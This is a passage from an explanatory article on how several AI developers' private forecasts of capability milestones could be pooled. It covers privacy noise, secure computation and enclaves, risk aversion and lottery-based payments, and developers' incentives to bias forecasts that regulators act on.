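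The guarantee covers reports but not wagers. Cummings and colleagues could extend it to wagers within a fixed range, but the payoffs would shrink much further. If wagers could vary between $5 million and $10 million, the expected payoffs of three developers at level 1 would fall to 14 percent of the ordinary ones. Equal wagers fixed in advance, which also keep the original mechanism free of bias, are a simpler solution because they reveal nothing. But A then knows exactly how much weight each rival's report has in the pooled forecast, and it needs those weights for the calculation above.

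### Noise in the pooled forecast

Randomising the payments doesn't stop A from subtracting its own report from the pooled forecast. The pooled forecast needs its own noise, usually Laplace noise, which *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) describes as the standard and simplest solution when a market publishes only one result. Small errors are the most likely, and larger ones are steadily rarer. The spread of the noise depends on how far one participant could move the result.

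If three developers wager equal amounts, one of them can move the average by up to a third by changing its report from 0 to 1. At level 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 1/3, or about 0.47. More than a fifth of the time, this noise would push the pooled forecast of 0.53 below 0 or above 1. Even if the operator replaced those values with 0 or 1 respectively, the noisy forecast would score about 0.68 on average if AI reached the milestone and 0.63 if it did not. A client that ignored the developers and always forecast 0.5 would score 0.75 either way.

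With 300 participants, the standard deviation would be less than half a percentage point. But an operator that recruited 297 outsiders to hide three developers' forecasts would give only 1 percent of the weight to the developers, whose private evidence it wanted to pool.

Other industries face the same trade-off. *A critical overview of privacy-preserving approaches for collaborative forecasting* (Gonçalves, Bessa and Pinson, 2020) reviews methods for companies that want to forecast together without sharing their data, using solar power as a test case. It concludes that adding noise for differential privacy invariably makes the forecasts worse.

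### Repeated questions and continuous markets

A client would probably want updates, and each update reveals more. Suppose the pooled forecast rises from 0.53 to 0.60 in a week when A is known to have finished a training run. If B and C haven't changed their reports, anyone who reads the forecast can work out that A raised its report by 0.2.

Protecting repeated forecasts takes much more noise, because the privacy levels of separate releases add up. Twelve monthly forecasts at level 1 amount to level 12, which allows a factor of about 160,000 instead of 2.7. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would take 12 times as much noise in each forecast. Frongillo and Waggoner describe a technique that reuses noise from one release to the next, so that the total privacy level grows much more slowly. With three developers, however, even the noise in a single release is too large. Gonçalves and colleagues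 found a similar problem in methods where companies fit a shared model together, because the results they exchange can reveal the original data after enough rounds.

A prediction market that trades continuously is the extreme case, because anyone watching the price can reconstruct every trade. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if the event happens, and an automated market maker sets the price by a formula based on the number of shares it has sold. Cummings and colleagues consider a market maker that adds noise to the share count before it sets the price. But traders can bet against the noise. A trader who thinks the right price is 50 cents can buy when noise pushes it down to 45 and sell when noise pushes it up to 55, making money on average at the market maker's expense.

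To keep its total loss below a fixed limit over an unlimited number of trades, the market maker has to let the noise fade, and the price then reveals each new trade. Cummings and colleagues prove that *e*^ε must grow faster than the number of trades. A larger *e*^ε means weaker privacy, so the guarantee becomes poor after many trades. The proof assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the current trade and that traders can buy fractions of a share.

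Frongillo and Waggoner avoid the result by charging a fee on each trade, large enough to cancel the average profit from betting against the noise. They also run the market in stages, with fees from each completed stage covering possible losses in the next. This limits the operator's loss however many people trade, but the limit is high. For a yes-or-no question at level 1, with noise that moves the price by no more than five cents 95 percent of the time, their formula gives a limit of about 90,000 times the most that one trade can pay out. A sponsor might accept a maximum loss of $90,000 if each trade can pay at most $1, but the design is no use to three developers with millions of dollars each at stake.

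### Hiding the reports from the operator

Even if forecasts are perfectly hidden from rivals, the operator ordinarily sees every one. METR shows how a trusted outsider can handle such secrets. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating that model see its output. But an organization that holds several companies' secrets also attracts attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems while a software fault left some output from sensitive models exposed. METR believes nobody found that output, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Gonçalves and colleagues note that companies are often unwilling to share data even with a central party they trust.

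With **secure multi-party computation**, no single party needs to see all the reports. In the simplest version, each developer splits its report into random-looking pieces and sends them to separate servers. Suppose the reports are percentages and the calculation keeps only the last three digits of every sum. A could split 80 into 437 and 643, which add up to 1,080 and so count as 80. B could split 50 into 912 and 138, and C could split 30 into 265 and 765. The first server adds its three pieces and gets 614, and the second gets 546. Together these make 160, or an average of 53.3 percent. Neither server's pieces alone reveal anything about an individual report, but combining the two sets would reveal all three reports. Calculating scores and payments takes more elaborate protocols based on the same principle.

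A cheating operator could also exploit the noise. In the randomised mechanism, random draws decide whether A wins $9.75 million or loses $3.93 million, and A can't check them without seeing its rivals' scores. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) points out that a dishonest operator can blame the noise for results it has manipulated. The paper proposes that the operator give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it generated the noise honestly without revealing the noise. Part of the randomness comes from a public procedure in which every party commits to a number before seeing the others' numbers, so the result is fair as long as one party is honest. The system was built for counts, such as votes, and would have to be adapted to wagering payments.

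**Trusted hardware** is another way to keep forecasts confidential. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts whatever it is working on, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the program it is running, which lets outsiders check the program before they send any data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program, check that the enclave is running it, and enter their balances. The program names the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. Developers could do the same with a program that averages their forecasts.

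The developers would still have to trust several companies. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection fails if the chip maker and the cloud provider work together against the users. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the cloud provider must guard the machines against physical attack. Software mistakes are a more ordinary danger. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security company found 28 problems, eight of them serious, in enclaves that Meta built to summarise private messages. In one case, the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint, so a malicious employee could have added spying software without changing the fingerprint. Meta fixed the serious problems before launch.

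Google now combines the two methods for statistics from Android phones. Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly find new ways to extract secrets from enclaves. The phones therefore encrypt their data in a form that an enclave can add up without reading, so a flaw in the hardware would not expose anyone's data. The system also adds differential privacy noise, which has little effect on a total covering millions of phones.

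None of these tools hides what the result implies. The poorer millionaire still learns that the other is richer, and even if a flawless machine computes the pooled forecast, A can subtract 0.8 from it to learn about the other reports. Secure computation protects the reports from the operator, but protecting them from rivals requires adding noise or releasing a less informative result.

With three developers, the noise does too much damage, so limiting who sees the result makes more sense. The program could send the pooled forecast only to the client, which has no report of its own to subtract. It could also settle ten milestones in one net payment, which would leave A with a single equation for 20 unknown reports. Honest reporting would still be best for a risk-neutral developer, because it cares only about its expected total payment. The client would have to keep the forecast confidential,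 since A could resume its subtraction as soon as the forecast became public. The operator also couldn't see individual reports, so it couldn't discard an outlier or favour a developer with a good record unless everyone agreed on a rule beforehand and wrote it into the program.

### Trials with AI developers

AI developers have started to use enclaves for a related problem. An outside evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret so that they don't end up in a model's training data, while the developer wants to keep its model secret. In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

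The first test with real secrets came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) reports that two outside evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or showing Google their questions. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI, used unpublished questions on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The other evaluator was Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

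The protection was incomplete. Trask and colleagues report that Google could not easily rewrite the model's software using only public components, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint, so AVERI had to trust the company whose model was being tested. Forecasters would face the same problem, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon run the largest clouds and also develop AI models. An operator could reduce this risk by splitting the reports between two rival clouds, as in the example with two servers.

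In other ways, pooling forecasts would be much easier than testing a model. It would need only three numbers as inputs and almost no computing, and the program is short enough for every developer to read in full, so nobody would have to accept hidden code. Trask and colleagues say that computing is no longer the main obstacle even for model tests, and that legal agreements and code review now take more effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

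The same technology could help settle the bets. If unreleased models count towards a milestone, an enclave could run a secret test on one and report only whether it passed the agreed threshold, so the developer would not have to reveal the model or its exact score. Rivals would still learn from a pass that someone had built such a model, and with only three developers they might easily guess who.

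## Risk-averse developers and payment in lottery tickets

The mechanisms described so far assume that developers are risk-neutral. But a $3 million loss can hurt a company more than a $3 million gain helps it. A start-up may have only a few months' cash, and its lenders may be able to demand early repayment if that cash falls below an agreed level. Even a rich company may act cautiously, because the manager who approves the wager could be blamed for a loss and get no share of a gain. The figures for A, B and C below are again illustrative.

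### The report that carries no risk

With an honest report of 0.8, A gains $2.20 million if AI reaches the milestone and loses $3.13 million if it doesn't. A can narrow this gap by changing its report. From Lambert and colleagues' payment formula, where *w* is A's wager and *W* is the total wagered:

payoff if reached − payoff if missed = 2 × *w*(1 − *w*/*W*) × (report − others' average report)

The gap disappears when A reports the wager-weighted average of the other reports, which is 0.4. A would then earn about $67,000 whatever happened, and the operator would learn nothing about A's evidence.

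A risk-averse developer therefore moves its report towards what it expects the others to report. This is worse for the client than moving it towards one half, because the report then understates the part of A's belief that its rivals don't share. If all three developers had seen A's evidence and reported 0.8, A would face no risk and have no reason to adjust its report.

Exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion, gives the size of the effect. A company values an amount of money *x* at −exp(−*ax*), where a larger *a* means more aversion to risk. Its best report satisfies:

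report odds = belief odds × exp[−2*a* × *w*(1 − *w*/*W*) × (report − others' average report)]

The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, so a belief of 0.8 has odds of 4. Suppose *a* is 0.1 per $1 million. A company with this *a* would pay about $50,000 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $1 million, and $4.3 million to avoid one that wins or loses $10 million. If A is this risk-averse and knows the other reports, it reports about 0.72. The change costs A $40,000 on average but cuts its possible loss from $3.13 million to $2.35 million.

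If all three developers are equally cautious and anticipate one another, they report about 0.73, 0.51 and 0.37. The pooled forecast hardly changes, at 0.54, because A's and C's errors are in opposite directions. But if A has had a breakthrough and puts the probability at 0.95 while its rivals average 0.1, it reports only 0.87. This raises its stated chance of failure from 5 to 13 percent, and no opposite error from another developer offsets it.

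An operator could calculate A's belief from A's report, but only if it knew *a* quite precisely. If the operator assumed that *a* was 0.1, it would infer a belief of 0.80 from a report of 0.72, but if *a* were actually 0.05, A's belief would be only 0.76.

### Smaller wagers

Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, credits the statistician Leonard Savage with two remedies for risk aversion: keep the payments small, or pay in chances of winning a prize. Small payments work because almost nobody is cautious about trivial sums. They also give almost nobody a reason to be careful or honest, as the figures for A show:

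| Wager by each developer | A's report at a belief of 0.8 | Average cost to A of a 0.1 misreport |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.57 | $333,000 |
| $10 million | 0.72 | $67,000 |
| $1 million | 0.79 | $6,700 |
| $100,000 | 0.80 | $670 |

An operator that raises the wagers to deter lying therefore makes cautious developers distort their reports more. Whether a wager is small depends on the company. If *a* were 0.001 per $1 million, which might suit a very large developer, A would report 0.799 even with a $10 million wager. Risk aversion over the wager itself is mainly a problem for smaller developers, unless managers at the large ones are protecting their careers.

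### When the milestone is also good for business

A company that would profit from AI reaching the milestone can use the wager as insurance. Suppose A's business gains $10 million if AI reaches the milestone, perhaps through new contracts. A needs money more if AI misses the milestone, so it wants the mechanism to pay more in that case. With *a* at 0.1 per $1 million, A's best report falls from 0.72 to about 0.55.

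The same motive can lead a pessimist to report a higher probability. If C's business loses $10 million when AI reaches the milestone, because a rival takes its customers, C reports about 0.57 instead of 0.38, assuming the others report honestly. The most optimistic and most pessimistic developers would then submit nearly the same number.

If A were risk-neutral, it would ignore the $10 million, because its report doesn't affect whether it receives that money. (A gain that depends on the published forecast is a separate problem.) A developer has reason to hedge only if it is risk-averse and has an outside stake in the event.

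Small wagers don't solve this problem. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that risk aversion hardly matters if the payoffs are small enough. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the expert's other wealth must also be independent of the event. Shrinking the wager, however far, raises A's report only from 0.55 to about 0.60, because A still values an extra dollar more if AI misses the milestone.

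Size also doesn't protect a large company if its outside stake is large. If *a* is 0.001 per $1 million and the business gain is $1 billion, A would report about 0.59 on a $10 million wager. The outside stake matters more for AI developers than the risk of the wager, because a major capability milestone could easily be worth far more to them than any sum they would put into a forecasting mechanism.

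Kadane and Winkler (1988), reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, extended the analysis and found particularly extreme distortions in an example with a market at equilibrium. To see how a market can cause them, suppose A can freely trade 50-cent contracts that pay $1 if AI reaches the milestone. A cautious developer A would buy contracts until it didn't want to bet more at that price. In the running example, it would buy enough to pay out about $12.5 million, then report exactly 0.5 to the operator. Its private belief would determine how many contracts it bought but would not affect its report.

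### Paying with a chance to win

Savage's other remedy keeps the stakes high. The operator uses the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize, instead of paying money in proportion to the score. Hossain and Okui (2013) developed a general version in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. After the event, the operator draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster wins if the squared error is below that number. A forecaster who reports 0.8 has a 96 percent chance of winning if AI reaches the milestone and a 36 percent chance if it doesn't.

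The proof is short. Let *P* be the overall chance of winning:

expected utility = utility of losing + *P* × (utility of winning − utility of losing)

The forecaster can change only *P*, so it maximises *P*, however much it dislikes risk. Since *P* is the expected Brier score, it does best by reporting its true belief. Hossain and Okui's 2009 working paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, shows that the rule also works for some people who don't maximise expected utility, as long as they always prefer a higher chance of the better prize.

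The weighted-score mechanism could use the same idea without a sponsor. The developers' shares of the $30 million pot always sum to one, so the operator could treat each share as that developer's chance of winning the whole pot. If AI reached the milestone, A would have a 41 percent chance of winning the $30 million, B 34 percent and C 26 percent (figures rounded). Every expected-utility maximiser would report honestly, provided it had no outside stake.

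But a cautious company would refuse to enter. A would have a 63 percent chance of losing its entire $10 million. With *a* at 0.1 per $1 million, A would have to be paid about $5.7 million to take part, whereas the ordinary mechanism is worth $0.9 million to it. The lottery makes honesty A's best strategy by exposing it to much more risk than it was trying to avoid.

A sponsor could offer each developer a separate prize and ask for no wagers. Each prize would have to be $6.7 million for a 0.1 misreport to cost a developer $67,000 on average, as it does in the ordinary mechanism. If developers reported honestly, the sponsor would pay out roughly $14 million on average.

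### How people respond to lottery payments

Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the exact mix of 100 coloured balls in an urn and reported the chance of drawing a particular colour, so the researchers knew the right answer. After ten practice rounds, each student played one round for money that depended on the squared error and one for a chance at a fixed prize. The average squared error was 170 with money and 106 with the lottery, which correspond to typical errors of about 13 and 10 percentage points. With money, more risk-averse students moved their reports further towards the middle, but with the lottery, risk aversion had no clear effect.

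Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the test with 120 people in Melbourne, comparing groups that each started with a different method. Risk-averse participants' answers were off by an average of 15 points when they were paid in money and 9 when they were paid by lottery. The two methods did about equally well for everyone else. This strengthens the earlier result because Erkal and colleagues kept all the answers, while Hossain and Okui had discarded some of the least accurate ones.

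Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the lottery's incentives made people honest. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn, then asked them to report that chance for a chance to win $8. All the students heard that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning. One group of about 60 also saw exactly how each possible report would affect their chances. That group gave false reports 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent in a group that didn't see the numbers.

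When the true chance wasn't one half, most of the false reports in the informed group were too close to one half. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, since it did not predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues point instead to how little a false report reduces the chance of winning. Someone who believes 0.8 and reports 0.7 lowers their overall chance of winning only from 84 to 83 percent, but raises their chance of winning if the unlikely outcome occurs from 36 to 51 percent. That change appeals to anyone who wants a reasonable chance of winning whichever outcome occurs.

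Danz and colleagues then removed the forecasting question and asked 162 people to choose between pairs of lottery tickets with the same odds as in the forecasting task. Most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. The theory assumes people want that pair, but many of the students didn't, so their forecasting answers came not only from confusion about how to state a probability.

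A company might misreport less often, since it can check the arithmetic. When Danz and colleagues gave students a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, false reports fell to 32.5 percent and no longer leaned towards the middle. *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, by Healy and Kagel, is closer to a company's situation because participants made some decisions in pairs and discussed them in writing. Under lottery payment, none of the pairs misreported on one easy question and 6.9 percent did on another. Healy and Kagel suspect that differences in screen design explain part of the gap between their results and the Pittsburgh results.

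On the same two questions, every pair also gave the correct answer under a linear rule, even though that rule rewards exaggeration. On another question, one pair noticed that reporting 100 raised their chance of winning from 52 to 60 percent, and did so. Most participants seem to have told the truth out of habit or a dislike of lying, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a company would do if it paid analysts to find the most profitable report.

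Healy recommends asking for the same information as a list of choices. Each row offers the company either $3 million if AI reaches the milestone or a fixed chance of $3 million regardless, such as 70 percent in one row and 80 percent in another. The percentage at which the company switches to the fixed chance is the probability it assigns to the milestone. The operator picks one row at random and pays according to the company's choice there, so a false answer can only give the company an option it likes less. This is easier to understand than a squared error, but a misreport reduces the company's expected payment by only half as much.

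### When the prize is worth less after the milestone

Lottery payment assumes that the prize is worth the same whether or not AI reaches the milestone. If A would value it half as much afterwards, perhaps because it would already have plenty of cash, then A cares less about winning in that case. The report odds become the belief odds multiplied by the ratio of the two values:

report odds = 4 × ½ = 2, so the report is 0.67

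If B and C felt the same way, they would report 0.33 and 0.18, and the pooled forecast would fall from 0.53 to 0.39. Healy's list of choices has the same flaw, and A would also report 0.67 under it.

Lotteries don't prevent hedging either. When A's business gains $10 million from the milestone, paying A in lottery tickets raises its report only to 0.60, the same as with a tiny wager. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limit, citing a 1995 proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can recover the probability if the forecaster has a stake in the event, unless the operator knows the forecaster's utility function completely.

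For a milestone that could transform the economy, the ratio might be far from one half. If money were worth a tenth as much to A afterwards, A would report 0.29. If A thought the milestone would make money worthless or prevent the operator from paying, its best report would be 0, however likely it thought the milestone was. If A instead expected to need much more computing power after the milestone, it might value money twice as much then and report 0.89. An operator that doesn't know these values can't tell whether a low report means that a developer thinks the milestone is unlikely or that it expects a payment to be worth less afterwards.

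Late payment causes a similar bias if the two outcomes settle at different times. Suppose the deadline is ten years away, A expects any success to come after two years, and the operator pays as soon as it knows the result. If A discounts future money at 8 percent a year, it values a payment after two years 1.85 times as much as the same payment after ten. Even a risk-neutral A would then report 0.88.

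The operator can remove this bias by making all payments on the deadline, whatever happens. But a misreport of 0.1 would then cost A only about $31,000 in today's money, and the manager who approved it might have left long before. Locking up the $10 million wager for ten years would also cost A about $3.1 million in today's money if the operator's account paid 4 percent interest, well above the $1.13 million A expects to win.

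Two developers could avoid some of these problems by making part of the payment up front. B might pay A $1 million now, and A would promise to pay back $5 million if AI missed the milestone. If A believed AI had a 0.8 probability of reaching the milestone, it would expect to break even, ignoring interest, and it could spend the money while money still mattered. But A might accept a worse deal because it needed cash, and B would have to trust A to pay its debt years later. A client interested in transformative AI could more safely ask about a narrower milestone due within a year or so, such as a benchmark score, that would not change the value of money much.

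## Developers with a stake in what the forecast says

If regulators, investors or rivals act on the pooled forecast, a developer may gain more from shifting it than from being accurate. The proof that honest reporting earns a developer the most covers only the mechanism's own payments, and the developer's other gains could be hundreds of times larger. The figures for A, B and C below are again illustrative calculations.

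### Reasons to report low or high

A developer that wants to avoid restrictions has a reason to understate the chance of a dangerous capability. It may also want to keep rivals from learning how close it is to one. Anthropic acted on this concern about rivals in 2026, when it redacted evidence from METR's assessment that might have helped other developers. The evidence that developers understate capabilities to avoid restrictions is weaker. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 expected fear of scrutiny to hold down published hacking scores, but the best score was higher than the median forecast.

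Fundraising and recruitment, by contrast, give developers a reason to make optimistic forecasts. Investors pay more for a company whose technology seems about to do valuable work, and researchers would rather join a field that is about to succeed. Todd found in 2026 that company leaders' public predictions had mostly been slightly too optimistic. That fits the motive, but sincere enthusiasm would produce the same pattern.

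One company can have reasons both to exaggerate and to downplay its forecast, because a milestone such as automated AI research may excite investors and alarm regulators. The direction of the bias then depends on who will see the forecast.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, June 2026) proposes that an outside agency give a set of AI models read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would forecast the probability of specific disasters over the next one to 12 months. If the probability rose above a set level, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing frontier development until the probability fell back below that level. Abaluck does not specify the level, but argues that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would require immediate action.

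AI evaluators have no shares in the companies they assess, but under Abaluck's proposal developers would still supply the evidence, and Abaluck warns that some might hide information to avoid a shutdown. The proposal's remedies are audits and penalties, including criminal liability. If the regulator used the developers' pooled forecast instead, a developer could mislead the regulator without hiding anything, by submitting a probability it didn't believe. A prosecutor would find that much harder to prove than the withholding of a file.

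### How far a report shifts

Let *v* be the value to a developer of moving the pooled forecast by one whole unit of probability, in whichever direction it prefers. Moving the forecast by 0.01 is then worth a hundredth of *v*. If the developer wagers *w* out of a total of *W*, shifting its report by *d* moves the pooled forecast by *d* × *w*/*W*. The shift also costs it *w*(1 − *w*/*W*) × *d*² in expected payments under the weighted-score mechanism. Its net gain is:

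*v* × (*w*/*W*) × *d* − *w*(1 − *w*/*W*) × *d*²

The gain is highest where one more small shift would add as much to the cost as to the benefit, which gives:

best shift = *v* / (2 × the others' total wagers)

The shift stops at 0 or 1, the limits of the report. Suppose A would gain $12 million for each unit the forecast fell. B and C have wagered $20 million between them, so A shifts its report by 12/40, or 0.3, and reports 0.5 instead of 0.8. This lowers the pooled forecast by 0.1, which gains A $1.2 million at a cost of $0.6 million in expected payments.

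A's own wager doesn't appear in the formula because a larger wager has two effects that cancel. It raises the penalty for misreporting, but it also gives A's report more weight in the pooled forecast. An operator therefore can't make A more honest by asking A to wager more. It has to ask B and C to wager more instead, and the table shows how much they would need to wager.

| A's gain per unit of pooled forecast | Others wager $20 million | Others wager $200 million | Others wager $2 billion | Others wager $10 billion |
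|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
| $100 million | to the limit | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| $1 billion | to the limit | to the limit | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A *v* of $1 billion is plausible. It would be that high if a pause would cost A $1 billion and each percentage point added to the pooled forecast made a pause one percentage point more likely. A would then report 0. This would cost it $4.27 million on average, but it would lower the pooled forecast by 0.27, saving A an expected $267 million. Limiting A's effect on the pooled forecast to 0.05 would take $10 billion in wagers from the other developers.

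A fixed trigger can make lying cheaper still. Suppose regulators will order a pause if the pooled forecast is 0.5 or more, and honest reports would put it at 0.53. Any one of the three developers could prevent the pause by lowering its report by slightly more than 0.1, at an average cost of about $67,000. It would have to guess the other reports, but it could lower its own further to be safe. A gradual response, such as limits on training that tighten as the forecast rises, would remove the sudden gain from getting the forecast below 0.5.

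Developers also have more reason to distort their reports if outsiders can see them individually. If investors could read A's report and each unit of it were worth $12 million to A, A would do best to shift its report by 0.9 instead of 0.3, because the other two reports would no longer dilute its influence. Keeping individual reports confidential therefore encourages honest reporting and also protects trade secrets.

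### When all three lean the same way

Averaging helps if developers' interests conflict. If A wants a lower forecast and B wants a higher one, and each shifts its report by 0.3, the pooled forecast stays at 0.53, although a client that read the individual reports would still be misled about both companies. But developers are likely to share their strongest motives, because a pause would hurt every frontier developer and a surge in investor enthusiasm would help them all.

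If each developer gains $12 million per unit drop in the pooled forecast, they report 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The pooled forecast then falls by the full 0.3, from 0.53 to 0.23, and each developer gains $3.6 million from the fall.

Developers as a group lose no money by shifting their forecasts, because the mechanism is budget-balanced. The profits they expect from the mechanism, each calculated from that developer's own beliefs, add up to $2.53 million, the same as with honest reports. A expects to make more than it would with honest reports, and C expects a loss. The wagers penalise a developer for being less accurate than its rivals, so much of the penalty disappears when everyone shifts their forecasts by the same amount. The developers don't need to collude, because each one's best shift doesn't depend on what the others report.

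More developers would reduce the bias, since each would face a larger total of others' wagers. If ten developers with the same motive wagered $10 million each, every report would shift by 0.07. There are too few frontier developers for this to help much when billions of dollars are at stake.

### Wanting rivals to lose

Competitors may also enjoy taking money from one another, or expect to benefit commercially when a rival loses money. Neither motive gives them a reason to change what they report. In the weighted-score mechanism, a higher score for A raises the average score and so lowers the payments to B and C. A therefore expects the same report to earn it the most and to cost its rivals the most.

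Spite strengthens the incentive to report honestly. If A valued each dollar that C lost as much as a dollar of its own, misreporting by 0.1 would cost A the equivalent of $100,000 instead of $67,000. If it felt the same about B as well, the figure would be $133,000. The reason to distrust the reports is what people outside the pool do with the forecast, not rivalry among its members.

### Paying a developer to be indifferent

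An operator that knew a developer's interests could cancel out their effect on its forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The mayor asks a forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the ceremony is held there. Under an ordinary scoring rule, the forecaster would still have a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

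Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule:

payment = proper score − the expert's own benefit from the decision

Adding the payment to the expert's benefit cancels the benefit and leaves only the proper score, so the expert does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this situation has this form, so any such rule must depend on the expert's interests.

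Suppose a regulator relies on A's forecast alone and a pause would cost A $100 million. The regulator could pay A its score, plus $100 million if it orders a pause, which would make A indifferent between pausing and continuing. Or it could pay the score but charge A $100 million if it allows work to continue. Both rules make honesty optimal, but A would refuse to join the second voluntarily. Boutilier shows that to guarantee participation, whatever experts expect to happen if they stay out, a decision maker may have to pay them as much as the largest difference in what the possible decisions are worth to them. Taxpayers would then be compensating an AI company for a safety measure. The regulator could instead make participation compulsory, much as an employer can require forecasts from its staff.

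Removing developers' motive to misreport costs more in a pool because the operator has to compensate every developer. If each of three developers loses $12 million times the pooled forecast, the operator can offset the loss by paying each one the same amount. At a forecast of 0.53, that comes to $6.4 million per developer and $19.2 million in total. Boutilier likewise finds that the subsidy needed in a market with self-interested experts grows in proportion to their number.

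The decision maker doesn't need to tell the expert how it will use the forecast. It only needs to promise to deduct whatever the expert gains from the resulting decision. A regulator could therefore keep its threshold secret. Secrecy without the deduction would make it harder for a developer to find a profitable misreport but would not remove the incentive to look for one.

The regulator must also know how much the decision is worth to the expert, which is harder. In Boutilier's analysis, if the decision maker knows each of these values only to within a range of width δ, an expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the decision maker always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. Even when the regulator uses the midpoint, a fairly narrow range of $10 million around a $100 million loss could let A gain up to $10 million. To guarantee that A's report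 was within 0.1 of its belief, the regulator would then have to pay about $1 billion per point of Brier score. Under the weighted-score mechanism with $10 million wagers, A earns only $6.67 million per point.

Asking A what a pause would cost wouldn't work either, because A would have a reason to inflate the figure. If the regulator paid A $120 million for a pause that cost $100 million, A would start to exaggerate the danger in order to be paused.

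Most misreports don't change the decision. If the threshold is 0.5, the decision is the same whether A reports 0.8 or 0.9. Boutilier therefore suggests concentrating the penalties around the threshold and making them heaviest where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

### What happens when the stake is secret

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study a decision maker who knows nothing about the experts' interests. In their main example, a city asks climate scientists about the risk of a hurricane before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. One scientist may have ties to a construction company, and another may own property that the barriers would spoil. They prove that if such interests exist and the decision depends at all on the forecasts, no finite budget can guarantee the decision that honest forecasts would have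 produced.

The reason is the same one that makes the shift in the formula above positive for any *v*. A tiny misreport barely reduces a developer's expected winnings, but the benefit of influencing the decision grows in proportion to the size of the misreport, so the developer always gains from some small misreport.

Wüthrich and colleagues also calculate how large the damage must be. When the decision is proportional to the average forecast, the unavoidable error is roughly:

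(sum of the experts' stakes / budget) × (sensitivity of the decision)² / number of experts

This leaves three ways to reduce manipulation: a larger budget, a less sensitive decision or more experts. In the formula, adding experts helps if the sum of the stakes stays constant. If each new AI developer has as large a stake as the others, the sum grows as fast as the number of developers, and the benefit disappears unless the budget grows too. In the ten-developer example above, the bias fell because each newcomer also brought $10 million in wagers.

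Their own mechanism comes close to this theoretical limit for a family of simple decision rules. Like Boutilier's, it puts the strongest incentives where the decision is most sensitive to the forecast. In a simulation based on data about loans in Uganda, it raised a lender's profits. But a loan officer's interest in helping a friend is small compared with what a frontier developer might lose in a pause.

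Bribery is easier to prevent. If an expert has no stake but a third party offers one, a large enough budget can make bribes unprofitable, because the briber must pay for them out of its own gain. In the running example, a computer-chip supplier that wanted a higher forecast would profit from bribing A only if each unit were worth more than about $64 million to it. This assumes, as Wüthrich and colleagues do, that the bribe is proportional to the whole forecast, so the briber also pays for the part A would have forecast without a bribe. A briber that knew the honest forecast could pay only for the increase, and would need much less.

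### Proving honesty at a cost

A forecast can still be informative when the forecaster has an outside stake in it, if everybody knows about the stake. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues analyse a prediction market with two traders, each of whom trades once. The first also earns more outside the market when the final price is higher. A vaccine maker would be in this position if health officials used a market on the coming flu season to decide how many doses to buy. The researchers find that in many cases the final price can still reflect everything both traders know.

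In a simplified version with the Brier score, everyone knows that A is either close to the milestone, with a belief of 0.8, or not close, with a belief of 0.3. A gains $2 million if investors conclude that it is close. A report of 0.8 wouldn't convince them, because a developer that believed 0.3 would also make it, losing $1.67 million in expected payments to gain $2 million. But a report of 0.85 would cost that developer slightly more than $2 million, so only a developer that was close would make it. If A is close, reporting 0.85 instead of 0.8 costs it about $17,000 in expected payments, and investors correctly conclude that it is close even though the report overstates its belief.

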